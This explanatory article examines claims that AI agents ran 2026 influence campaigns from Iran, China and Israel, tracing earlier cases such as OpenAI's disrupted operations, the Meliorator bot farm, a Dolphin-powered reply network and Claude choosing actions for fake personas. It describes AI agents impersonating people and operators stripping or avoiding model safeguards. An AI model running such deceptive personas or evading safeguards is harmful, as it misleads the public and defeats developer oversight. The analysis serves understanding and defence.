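# Why US officials called the 2026 AI-agent influence operations the first of their kind

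## What US officials said was new, and the terms needed to follow it

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, it usually works through fake accounts that pose as ordinary people and post on behalf of a government or a paying client. For years, people had to write the posts, run the accounts and argue with strangers. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had handed much of that work to AI agents, which are AI systems that operate software and carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper they regarded this as new.

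The Times described four campaigns. Investigators traced one to Iranian state-backed actors, one to Chinese state-backed actors and two to private companies in Israel, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's account of the article, published by The Express Tribune as *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Hundreds of agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, shared popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and attacked the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had announced in August that it had removed 35 accounts from an Iranian network that closely matched this description,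 according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, has responded publicly, calling its work a defensive experiment.

### Five claims in one

The phrase "first-of-their-kind" comes from the headline and opening sentence of The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). What the officials and researchers told the Times, as other outlets relay it, is more specific. It comes apart into five claims, and most of them could hold or fail without the others:

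1. Agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the fake accounts to coordinating what they said.
2. People did little once the agents were running.
3. The campaigns reached a speed and scale that people could not easily manage themselves.
4. The models behind the agents were Chinese and open-weight, which means that anyone can download them, change them and run them on their own computers. (The press often says "open-source".)
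5. The operators had removed the models' safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests.

The outlets agree on the Chinese models, but they word the other claims differently, sometimes enough to change what evidence would be needed to confirm a claim.

News reports differ on how much of a campaign the agents handled. The Jerusalem Post says "every stage", while Anadolu says "nearly the entire process". *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists account creation, content, publishing and interaction with other users, and describes these as multiple parts of a campaign. The strong version of the claim fits only a campaign in which agents handle every stage, not one in which they do most of the work and a person still buys the accounts or decides the message.

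Reports differ more on how much people did, and the two extremes come from the same reporter, Daniel Edelson of the Israeli news site ynet. In a one-paragraph news flash, *ניו יורק טיימס* (Edelson, 2026), he wrote that the new bot armies work entirely without human involvement. In a full article published less than an hour later, *"מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד": "צבא הבוטים" של איראן* (Edelson, 2026), he wrote that the accounts post and argue *almost* without it. The Russian-language site Israelinfo also used "almost" in *NYT: Китай, Иран и Израиль строят автономные армии ботов для сетевой пропаганды* (2026). It is fairer to hold the officials to this milder wording, because somebody still chose the aims, picked a model and started the agents.

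The Jerusalem Post reports the officials' view that AI gave these campaigns speed and scale beyond what human users "could organically achieve", and adds that the agents filled the fake profiles rapidly. The figures given, hundreds of agents and thousands of accounts, are weak evidence for this claim because a handful of people with ordinary automation can also control thousands of accounts. The figures don't measure whether the agents kept each account talking plausibly to strangers, which is harder to do by hand.

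Accounts of the safeguards also differ. Edelson writes that the operators removed built-in protections. Al Bayan reports officials as saying that this happened "in a number of cases", so perhaps not in all four campaigns. Israelinfo first writes that the models had no barriers against opening fake accounts or posing as real people in debates, and later that Chinese open models let developers switch such protection off. Whether a barrier was missing or removed affects who is responsible. If a model never refused, the operator needed no special skill and the developer's choices deserve more attention.

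### What the officials held back from claiming

The officials described these campaigns as among the first of their kind. The Jerusalem Post reported that the campaigns marked "one of the first times" that agents running on Chinese-made models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, and Anadolu reported that they were "among the first known cases". Edelson writes "for the first time", without that qualification.

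The hedged sentence also applies only to operations in which agents running on Chinese models carried out the whole campaign. It would still be true if an earlier operation had run end to end on an American model, or if one had used a Chinese model for only half the stages. The word "known" narrows the claim further by excluding any operation run well enough to escape detection.

No one claimed that the campaigns were well executed. Anadolu calls them "relatively crude", and Al Bayan attributes a similar judgement to security researchers, who thought the trend mattered more than the campaigns themselves because better systems could hold conversations that are hard to tell from human ones. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agents "have an ability to blend in and look more like a human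 user". He was describing agents in general, so his remark is not evidence that the Iranian or Chinese accounts blended in.

These accounts do not name the officials. They do name outside experts, Crichton and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who explain the technology but do not vouch for the facts of the four campaigns. At least one named source, Meta, has addressed human involvement. It wrote in its August report, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that AI is now part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta was describing a trend, though, and any given campaign may involve more human work than that.

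The Chinese campaign is the least documented part of the story. Anadolu reports that investigators traced it to state-backed actors, and Al Bayan reports that China had "tested" the same methods. The retellings give almost no other details, and they include no target audience, sample of the content or follower count. "Tested" could mean something short of a campaign, so it is unclear whether the Chinese accounts ever tried to persuade anyone. Most of what outsiders can examine therefore concerns Iran and IntelEye.

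### The stages of an operation, through one fake account

Judging whether agents handled "every stage" requires a list of stages. The best-developed list is in Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins's *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), which draws on the kinds of abuse that Meta's threat intelligence teams deal with. It sets out a chain of ten phases, from acquiring assets (accounts, email addresses, phone numbers, even offices) through disguising them and engaging with people to keeping the operation alive. Nimmo and Hutchins meant the chain to cover scams and espionage as well as propaganda, and they stress that it is modular, in that not every operator goes through every phase. Defenders can disrupt at least part of an operation by breaking the chain at any one phase.

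Readers need only seven simpler stages to follow the claims of September 2026. The account below is invented and belongs to a fictional Marcy Dolan, a dental receptionist in Phoenix who no longer likes her congressman.

Posting as Marcy requires an account. An operator can register a new one, which usually takes an email address or phone number, or buy an existing one. IntelEye's co-founder says his company bought its accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents opened them all.

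A **persona** is the invented person an account pretends to be. Marcy gets a face, a job, a city and some harmless posts about her dog. In a real Iran-linked network that Meta broke up on Instagram, the operators gave their personas detailed backstories, occupations such as political scientist and satirical cartoonist, and several AI-generated profile photos each, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted*.

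**Writing.** Someone or something produces the text and pictures: a joke about petrol prices, a complaint about the congressman's voting record.

**Posting.** The material has to go up on the platform, at hours when a receptionist in Phoenix would be awake.

Marcy comments under a local journalist's post and replies to people who answer her. Nimmo and Hutchins count any attempt to interact with people outside the operation, successful or not, as engagement. Their example is Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network whose posts typically drew no response from anyone but its own accounts.

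**Coordinating** means making one operator's message look like a widely shared opinion. Forty other accounts click "like" on Marcy's joke and repeat its point in different words. The Instagram network in The Record's report had a second layer of accounts for this purpose.

**Adjusting** means changing an operation in response to what happens to its posts and accounts. If a joke about petrol does well and one about tariffs does badly, the operation posts more jokes about petrol. If the platform removes six accounts, the operation replaces them with six more.

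Writing is only one of the seven, so even if an AI system does all of Marcy's writing, somebody in an office still has to do most of the day's work.

### Scripted bot, chatbot, agent

News reports use "bot" for almost any automated account, and several retellings of the Times article call the agents bots. Three different things could be running Marcy's account, and one question from a stranger is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a man in Tempe replies to her and asks which high school she went to.

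A scripted bot is a program that follows fixed rules. It might publish the next line on a list every four hours and repost anything with a certain hashtag. It would either not answer the man in Tempe or send him a stock phrase that has nothing to do with high schools. Scripts like this can run many accounts, but readers can often spot them by scrolling through a few dozen posts.

A chatbot is an AI system that answers a person's requests and leaves the person to act on the answers. An employee running Marcy with a chatbot asks it for ten comments about the congressman in the voice of a Phoenix receptionist, picks four, and pastes them into the app. The man in Tempe gets a sensible reply only after the employee notices his question, puts it to the chatbot, and copies the answer back.

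An agent closes that gap. Software around the model gives it a goal and the current state of affairs, such as the page open in a browser. The model outputs the next action, such as opening the notifications or typing a reply. The software carries out the action, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle. The operator might write one instruction about who Marcy is and what she is to promote. When the man's question arrives, the agent can look up what Marcy has already told people about her past, name a school that fits, and go on to the next notification without anyone in the office knowing about the exchange.

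The September report contrasted these operations with earlier ones. According to Al Bayan, security officials saw a danger in AI moving beyond making a fake image or writing a misleading post to carrying out several parts of the campaign itself. An Iranian operation from 2024 shows the older pattern. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts that generated long articles and short comments in English and Spanish. The articles appeared on five websites, and the comments were posted under more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. The operators used ChatGPT to write the text but had to maintain the sites and personas by other means.

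The three are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. A programmer can write a script that posts on a fixed timetable and calls on a language model for fresh text each time, or one that passes every incoming reply to the model and publishes whatever comes back. Marcy would then answer the man in Tempe within seconds, with no person involved and no agent either, because the script fixes each step in advance and the model supplies only the words. To him, the script and an agent would look alike, so fluent automatic replies do not establish that an agent ran an account. To establish that, investigators need the operator's own software or testimony, the records of the company whose model it used, or traces that only the platform can see.

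One agent can run many accounts, and several agents can share the work of running one account, so figures such as "hundreds of agents" and "thousands of accounts" can't be converted into each other.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Every agent relies on a model, and who can interfere with that model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can watch how they use it and cut them off, as OpenAI did with the Storm-2035 accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and run it on their own machines. According to Al Bayan's summary, Chan's main point to the Times was that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can step in when somebody abuses its closed model, while the developer of an open model has much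 less power to do so. Edelson goes further and writes that no technology company can shut down an open model.

The same difference explains why removing safeguards is associated with open weights. Some safeguards are filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and a person who runs the model privately can leave them off. Others are trained into the weights, and someone who has the weights can weaken the model's refusals with further training. A user of a hosted model can do neither, and has to find wording that gets past the safeguards while the developer may be watching.

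Open weights also limit what anyone can later prove. OpenAI could describe the Storm-2035 operators' work because they had used its systems. When Marcy runs on a downloaded model on a private server, the model's developer has no record of her. Platforms can still see the accounts and what they do, but they mostly have to infer how much of it an agent decided and how much a person did.

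## 2024: people using chatbots to write for accounts they ran

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, its first account of people using its models for influence operations. The report covers five operations that the company had disrupted over the previous three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it could see what the operators had asked for and then look for the same text on social media.

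The press also used the word "first" in 2024, when Digital Watch's *Meta discovers 'likely AI-generated' content praising Israel* called a report Meta had issued a day earlier the first to reveal AI-written text in influence operations. The practice predated the report, as the Chinese operators had been using OpenAI's models since at least 2023. Renée DiResta, then at Stanford, had led a team that saw AI-generated accounts replying to people on Twitter. She explained in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that outside researchers could not say for certain that a state had produced any particular post.

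### What the operators asked for

One of the Russian operations, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar for its poor English, worked mainly on the messaging app Telegram. Its operators had the model fix code that was apparently meant to post on Telegram automatically. They then had it write replies to specific Telegram posts in Russian and English, with the English replies written as invented Americans from both sides of politics. At least a dozen accounts posted the replies, probably automatically, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the model obtained the accounts or chose the targets. The operators evidently didn't check every comment, because some included the model's refusal messages.

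Doppelganger, the other Russian operation, was already known for imitating news websites to weaken support for Ukraine. It used four groups of ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI thought was consistent with several specialised teams. The operators used the accounts to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, translate what seem to have been original articles written in Russian, correct articles in French, and turn articles from a German-language site into Facebook posts. The operators supplied the websites, the videos and the memes, some of them years old. The model refused their requests for cartoons of European politicians. At least once, they mistakenly captioned a video about Gaza with a comment about Ukraine and posted it in the motor vehicles section of 9GAG, a meme-sharing site.

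Spamouflage, the Chinese network, used ChatGPT to correct code, summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government, and write comments and articles in several languages. AI wrote only a minority of its output. The same accounts posted awkward English, apparently written by a person, both before and after the AI comments, so the staff had not fully switched to AI. ChatGPT also helped with the code for a website that published personal information about Chinese critics abroad and called them traitors, but it did not write that material.

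The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), the Iranian operation in the May report, used the model to write and proofread English and French articles for its website, usually the day before they appeared. The model also supplied headlines and subject tags. Software probably added the tags to the site, since the operators generated them immediately before publication and one set included the model's reply to the request.

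By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hacking groups. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that most of the AI use came in an intermediate phase, after operators had obtained email addresses and social media accounts but before they published anything. It also described a few networks that had used AI for more of the work.

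### One campaign, stage by stage

The Israeli campaign is the easiest to reconstruct because two companies saw different parts of it. OpenAI saw the text that STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, generated with OpenAI's models. Meta saw the accounts, and its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes how STOIC obtained and ran them. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and posted about the Gaza war mostly to people in the United States and Canada.

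The table follows the seven stages of an operation. "None reported" means that neither company described any use of AI at that stage.

| Stage | Part played by AI | Part played by people and paid services |
|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts | None reported | The firm used fake and hijacked accounts and probably bought replacements from account farms, which produce them in bulk |
| Building personas | ChatGPT's models wrote biographies to fit a chosen age, gender and location; an older kind of image generator made many of the profile pictures | The operators specified the personas and gave several accounts the same picture |
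| Writing | The models wrote and edited articles and comments | The operators set the topics |
| Posting | None reported | The operators published on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and four websites, and used North American proxy servers to hide where they were |
| Engaging with strangers | The models wrote comments that appeared under posts by politicians and news outlets | The operators chose where to put them |
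| Coordinating | The models wrote replies for the firm's accounts to leave under one another's posts | The firm appears to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam |
| Adjusting | None reported | The operators replaced accounts that Meta removed and moved others from one topic to another |

The posting stage is the least certain, because neither company explained how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts. STOIC could have used a script, as Bad Grammar apparently did. But neither company described anything like an agent, and the comments make one unlikely. Many had nothing to do with the posts they answered. For example, one complaint about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. Sometimes two or more accounts with the same face replied to the same post.

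The firm also tried to use the models to research people in Israel who had commented publicly about the Histadrut, a trade union organisation. The models refused to supply personal information.

The campaign was expensive even though it used AI. DiResta described it as a $2 million operation, drawing on a New York Times investigation that found Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the work. To DiResta, the firm did not seem particularly good at any part of the job.

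### How far the operations spread

OpenAI scored each operation on the Breakout Scale, a measure that Ben Nimmo, the author of its May report, had devised before joining the company. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations into six categories by what observers can see of their spread:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
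3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Bad Grammar scored 1 and the other four scored 2. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased any operation's audience.

The numbers behind those scores are small. Doppelganger's posts on 9GAG typically drew five to ten upvotes, mainly from its own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. On X, its posts typically had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which led OpenAI to suspect fake sharing. One Spamouflage post attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia drew ten comments, all from the operation's own accounts. IUVM had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on the Russian network VKontakte and 274 on another, Odnoklassniki.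 Meta removed 510 STOIC accounts from Facebook, and roughly the same number of accounts followed the firm's Facebook Pages. Another 2,000 or so followed its Instagram accounts, and some of the followers may have been ones it bought.

Early removal explains some of this. Meta disabled many STOIC accounts before its investigation began, and OpenAI acknowledged that its engagement figures for the firm might be incomplete for that reason. OpenAI could also report only the operations it had caught, so its sample would not include operators who hid better or used another company's model.

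Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour, so a low score does not prove that nobody changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a later paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. That objection applies less to the campaigns of May 2024, most of which posted comments in busy public places, than it would to an operation that quietly befriended a few hundred people.

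### Iran's second operation, August 2024

Storm-2035, which OpenAI reported on 16 August 2024, is the closest earlier comparison for the Iranian accounts of 2026. Both operations used accounts that posed as Americans to comment on US politics, but Storm-2035's accounts took opposing sides. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) includes examples of one X account calling on people to dump Kamala Harris and another calling on them to dump Trump. Some of the operation's five websites posed as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones, with articles that typically ran to 700 to 900 words.

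The operators used ChatGPT to write for the accounts, which they ran themselves. They sometimes pasted in other social media users' comments and asked for rewritten versions. The accounts mixed political posts about the election, Gaza and Israel's presence at the Olympics with posts about fashion and beauty, possibly to look more like ordinary people. OpenAI reported that October that the operators had also asked ChatGPT for tips on raising their engagement.

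Some of the operation's accounts may have predated ChatGPT. Its one Instagram persona, a supposed supporter of Scottish independence, had links to an Iranian campaign that Meta exposed in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's public launch. It seems the operators already knew how to run fake accounts and used ChatGPT to write for them more quickly.

Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company saw no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. It rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. After Microsoft exposed some of the websites, one of the operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's, but OpenAI never found the article online.

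The activity continued after the bans. In February 2025, OpenAI banned five more accounts whose tweets and articles had appeared on outlets tied to IUVM and Storm-2035, according to its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025). The method had barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025, when OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described operators prompting ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as local residents then posted on X.

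### Cheaper content without an audience

OpenAI summed up its May findings as "evolution, not revolution". Franklin and colleagues reported that Meta had seen no new AI-driven tactic that would stop it from disrupting these networks, partly because its investigators looked at how accounts behaved rather than what they posted. Both companies had an interest in reassuring the public, because OpenAI had supplied the tools and Meta had hosted the accounts.

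DiResta, who had no product to defend, came to much the same view. She argued that propaganda has to be made and then distributed, and that AI had helped with production but had not solved distribution. Content is unlikely to have an effect unless real people like it and share it. Nimmo told NPR, in an interview that appeared in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He also warned against complacency, because operations that fail for years can suddenly gain an audience if nobody is looking for them.

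US intelligence agencies reached a similar judgement that September. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. It reported that Iranian actors were using AI to help produce social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish, much as OpenAI had described. Pro-China actors were using AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drug use, immigration and abortion. An official from the office told reporters that the agencies considered AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to an NPR story on Michigan Public's website (2024).

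The office also said the danger to US elections would depend on whether foreign actors could get past the restrictions built into many AI tools without being caught, develop sophisticated models of their own, and get the content to the right people. An open-weight model without safeguards largely meets the first two conditions, but reaching the right people would still require accounts that people noticed and believed.

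## 2024 and 2025: networks that posted and replied automatically

The operators that OpenAI caught in 2024 used a chatbot for writing and did most of the rest themselves. By then, other operators were using software to post and reply, and one of them may have a better claim to be first than the campaigns of September 2026. The candidates are a Russian bot farm, a network of automatic repliers in the US election, a commercial service that ran on Anthropic's Claude, and a propaganda system that the Chinese company GoLaxy described in leaked internal documents. Investigators saw the first three at work, but outsiders know about GoLaxy mostly from those documents.

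### The Russian bot farm

On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts to disrupt a bot farm, which is software that creates false personas and runs their accounts. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led the software's development, which began in 2022. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, a Russian security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the bot farm. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called the actions "a first in disrupting a Russian-sponsored Generative AI-enhanced social media bot farm". Wray's claim of a first included several qualifiers, as did the US officials' claim in 2026.

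The FBI, a US military cyber unit and agencies from the Netherlands and Canada analysed the software, called Meliorator, and published excerpts of its code in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). The operator's control panel had one tab for "souls", the invented identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities could perform. To make a soul, the operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in anything left blank, such as location, political views and life story. It then registered the account on X and passed the site's verification checks by itself. A thought was a ready-made scenario, such as commenting on somebody's post with a video, which the operator could assign to one soul or a group.

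Meliorator therefore automated the work of obtaining accounts, a stage of STOIC's campaign in which neither OpenAI nor Meta had reported any use of AI. It could have opened Marcy Dolan's account and given her a home in Phoenix. Because its bots could copy one another's messages, it could also have had other accounts repeat her opinions.

It is less clear how much of this was AI. AI tools made the profile pictures. The agencies write that Meliorator could also formulate messages with a topic and framing to suit each type of persona, but they name no language model. Meliorator used Faker, an open-source tool that produces made-up data, for personal details. The Justice Department's example posts, from October and November 2023, needed little writing because most were videos of Vladimir Putin. In one, posted by a supposed Minneapolis resident called Ricardo Abbott, Putin described parts of Poland,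 Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had liberated them. According to the FBI, the most legitimate-looking type of persona had no ties to AI, and the operators built it from data gathered online.

Meliorator was weakest at conversation. It could answer direct messages but generally did not, to limit the need to respond in real time. It was essentially a large scripted bot with some AI components, and people still chose the types of persona, the scenarios and the political line. As of June 2024 it worked only on X, although its code also referred to Facebook and Instagram.

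### A network that only replied

Another network on X posted only replies to other users' posts. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University counted at least 686 accounts that had published more than 130,000 of these replies between January and September 2024. The accounts posed as conservatives, supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also replied to posts about hockey, baseball and other sports, probably as camouflage.

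A language model wrote each reply to fit the post above it. If a stranger complained about the border, the account did too and blamed the Democrats. But the accounts did not respond to people who answered them. Under this system, Marcy could have remarked on the congressman under a journalist's post, but she could not have told the man in Tempe where she went to school.

Linvill and Warren could identify the model because the accounts kept publishing text that the operator had meant to hide. On 7 May 2024, one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests than most, and many replies then included Dolphin's name. The accounts also published parts of the operator's instructions, which were to write from a right-wing perspective, stay within a character limit and, in some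 cases, avoid mentioning Israel or gambling. A few replies contained baffling remarks about saving kittens. Linvill and Warren traced these to text that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published to discourage the model from refusing requests.

Linvill and Warren don't describe Dolphin as open-weight, but the web pages they cite are about versions built on open-weight models from the French company Mistral. So in mid-2024 an operator had already moved from an American hosted model to an open one with weakened safeguards. Hartford had weakened them and given the model away, so the operator didn't have to do it. Nobody outside the network knows why it moved. OpenAI may have cut the operator off, or the operator may have wanted fewer refusals or lower costs. The network's output rose sharply from the middle of June, about when it changed models, but the first presidential debate was later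 that month, and the election calendar could explain the rise just as well.

People evidently made the larger decisions. Someone had chosen many of the banner images to match the profile pictures. The political topics also came and went in bursts. The accounts attacked three Democratic senators in May over a proposed World Health Organization pandemic treaty and praised a North Carolina voter identification law during three separate periods. That pattern looks like someone changing the instructions, although Linvill and Warren could not observe this directly. It is also unclear whether the model chose which posts to answer, since a script that searched for candidates' names could have done so.

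The researchers thought it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast ran the network. Its mix of national races, primaries and a state law did not suggest a foreign government either. They considered a domestic campaign possible, "if not likely". The accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, and received roughly one like for every 40 posts. A typical reply still got several dozen views because it appeared under a post that people were already reading. Linvill and Warren compared this to a yard sign that drivers see as they pass.

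The Russian investigative outlet The Insider reported on another such network, in which about 80 percent of the accounts were created in September and October 2024. A quarter of the network's posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a person to type. This speed is good evidence that the posting was automated, but not that an AI agent was involved.

Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, reported in *How the Epstein Files Blew Up a Pro-Trump AI Bot Network* that the bots on one network fell into infighting once the messages around them split. The accounts seem to have been echoing nearby messages without a common plan. To keep hundreds of accounts to one message, an operator would have needed a person giving orders or agents that could check what the others were saying.

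### Claude decides when to speak

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic reported a network in which its model, Claude, made some of the decisions about what the accounts did. A professional influence-for-hire service ran the network, which was the most novel case in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The service had more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and worked for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, helped create the personas and keep them consistent, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

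The option to ignore a post may matter most. A simple script would have Marcy comment on every post that named the congressman, whereas Claude could read the post and conclude that a dental receptionist would scroll past it. Real people ignore nearly everything they see online, so an account that often stays quiet looks more human.

Anthropic described Claude as an "orchestrator" and wrote that users were beginning to run such systems "semi-autonomously". "Semi-autonomously" seems about right, because Anthropic's case summary does not describe Claude finding clients, obtaining accounts or changing the strategy, and the operator kept a separate set of political narratives for each client. Claude's work, as Anthropic describes it, was closer to answering the same question about each post than to planning a campaign. Still, Claude was deciding what to do as well as what to say, and none of the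 operators in OpenAI's reports of May 2024 had let a model decide what to do.

Anthropic banned the operator. Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it has better evidence of what Claude decided than of what followed on X and Facebook. Anthropic wrote that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, which may mean no more than that its bots liked or commented on those people's posts. None of the content went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred to promote moderate political views for a long period. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state.

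The table compares the three networks at each stage of an operation.

| Stage | Meliorator | The network of repliers | The service using Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts | Software registered them | Unknown | No role for Claude reported |
| Building personas | Software filled in a type that the operator had picked | People made at least some of the choices | The operator and Claude shared the work |
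| Writing | Software could formulate messages; the agencies name no language model | An OpenAI model, then Dolphin | Claude |
| Posting | Software followed prepared scenarios | Apparently automatic | Bot accounts acted on Claude's decisions |
| Engaging with strangers | Software liked, shared and commented but tended to avoid direct messages | The model wrote one reply and never followed up | Claude chose whether to like, share, comment or stay silent |
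| Coordinating | Bots copied one another's messages | The operator's instructions apparently set the line | The operator kept a set of narratives for each client |
| Adjusting | None reported | The operator changed models and targets | None reported |

Across these networks, software handled nearly every stage, but no single network automated them all. Meliorator could open accounts but wrote little to other users. Claude could assess a conversation, but Anthropic did not report it opening accounts. Nobody reported software that changed a campaign based on its results.

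### GoLaxy on paper and in use

GoLaxy's documents describe a system that would combine more of these parts. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The pages came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Goldstein brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin, and they made their findings public that August. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the documents in September.

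The documents described how the company would collect millions of pieces of data from social media, build psychological profiles of the people it wanted to influence, and work out which message suited each target. It would then deliver the messages through fake accounts that could survive attempts to remove them. The documents also contained dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

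Accounts of how much of this GoLaxy had used vary considerably, even among people close to the research. On the archive's web page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". The Record reported that, according to the documents, the personas were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan and possibly in the United States. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) was more cautious, saying that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

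The two researchers were even more cautious in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal affairs site Lawfare. Benson said that the claims of success in Hong Kong came from the documents and that nobody had analysed them objectively. He said that a disgruntled employee had leaked the files and that some looked like presentations to potential clients. He could not say whether GoLaxy had few or many personas, because researchers had trouble finding them on real platforms. In Taiwan, the party that the campaign opposed won the 2024 election, though it might have won by more without the campaign.

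Goldstein said that the diagrams showed older kinds of neural network, and that he and Benson had begun to "extrapolate" a move to generative AI from partnerships GoLaxy advertised on its website, including one with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. The Record's article describes DeepSeek as part of GoLaxy's method for animating the personas. If Goldstein's later account is right, the documents are weak evidence that language models were running GoLaxy's accounts in Hong Kong or Taiwan. He was also unsure what the company was collecting about Americans. A folder of lawmakers' photographs suggests interest in them but does not prove that anyone tried to influence them.

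Renée DiResta, who took part in the same conversation, had reasons to discount the claims in the documents. Contractors who run influence operations tend to exaggerate, and she said leaked Chinese documents typically list how many messages the staff sent but include little about the responses. In her team's earlier studies of Chinese networks, most accounts never received a response.

In *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, writes that GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that would produce and spread comments, reposts and likes autonomously. But fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing, and researchers had found that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns.

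Ohlberg also places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that sells services for monitoring and steering public opinion, mostly to domestic government offices. Many of the industry's products manage human commentators. One, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator hand out tasks and talking points and check who has completed them. These firms have reason to want language models for work abroad because they are short of staff who can write convincingly in foreign languages.

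GoLaxy denied everything when New York Times reporters contacted it, and Goldstein saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide those relationships, but they are not evidence of whether its personas worked. Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation of direct government control.

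In May 2026, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) again described GoLaxy as engaging targets through adaptable AI personas. Its evidence supports only the narrower statement that, by 2025, GoLaxy had designed a system covering most stages of an operation and claimed to have used its technology on two populations. Such a claim in a company's own files gives investigators a lead, but it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's records of what Claude did or the agencies' analysis of Meliorator's code.

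### The forecast of AI swarms

In June 2025, 22 researchers warned of operations more autonomous than any of these. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
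3. They adapt in real time to the platform and to people's reactions.
4. They need minimal human oversight.
5. They can operate on more than one platform.

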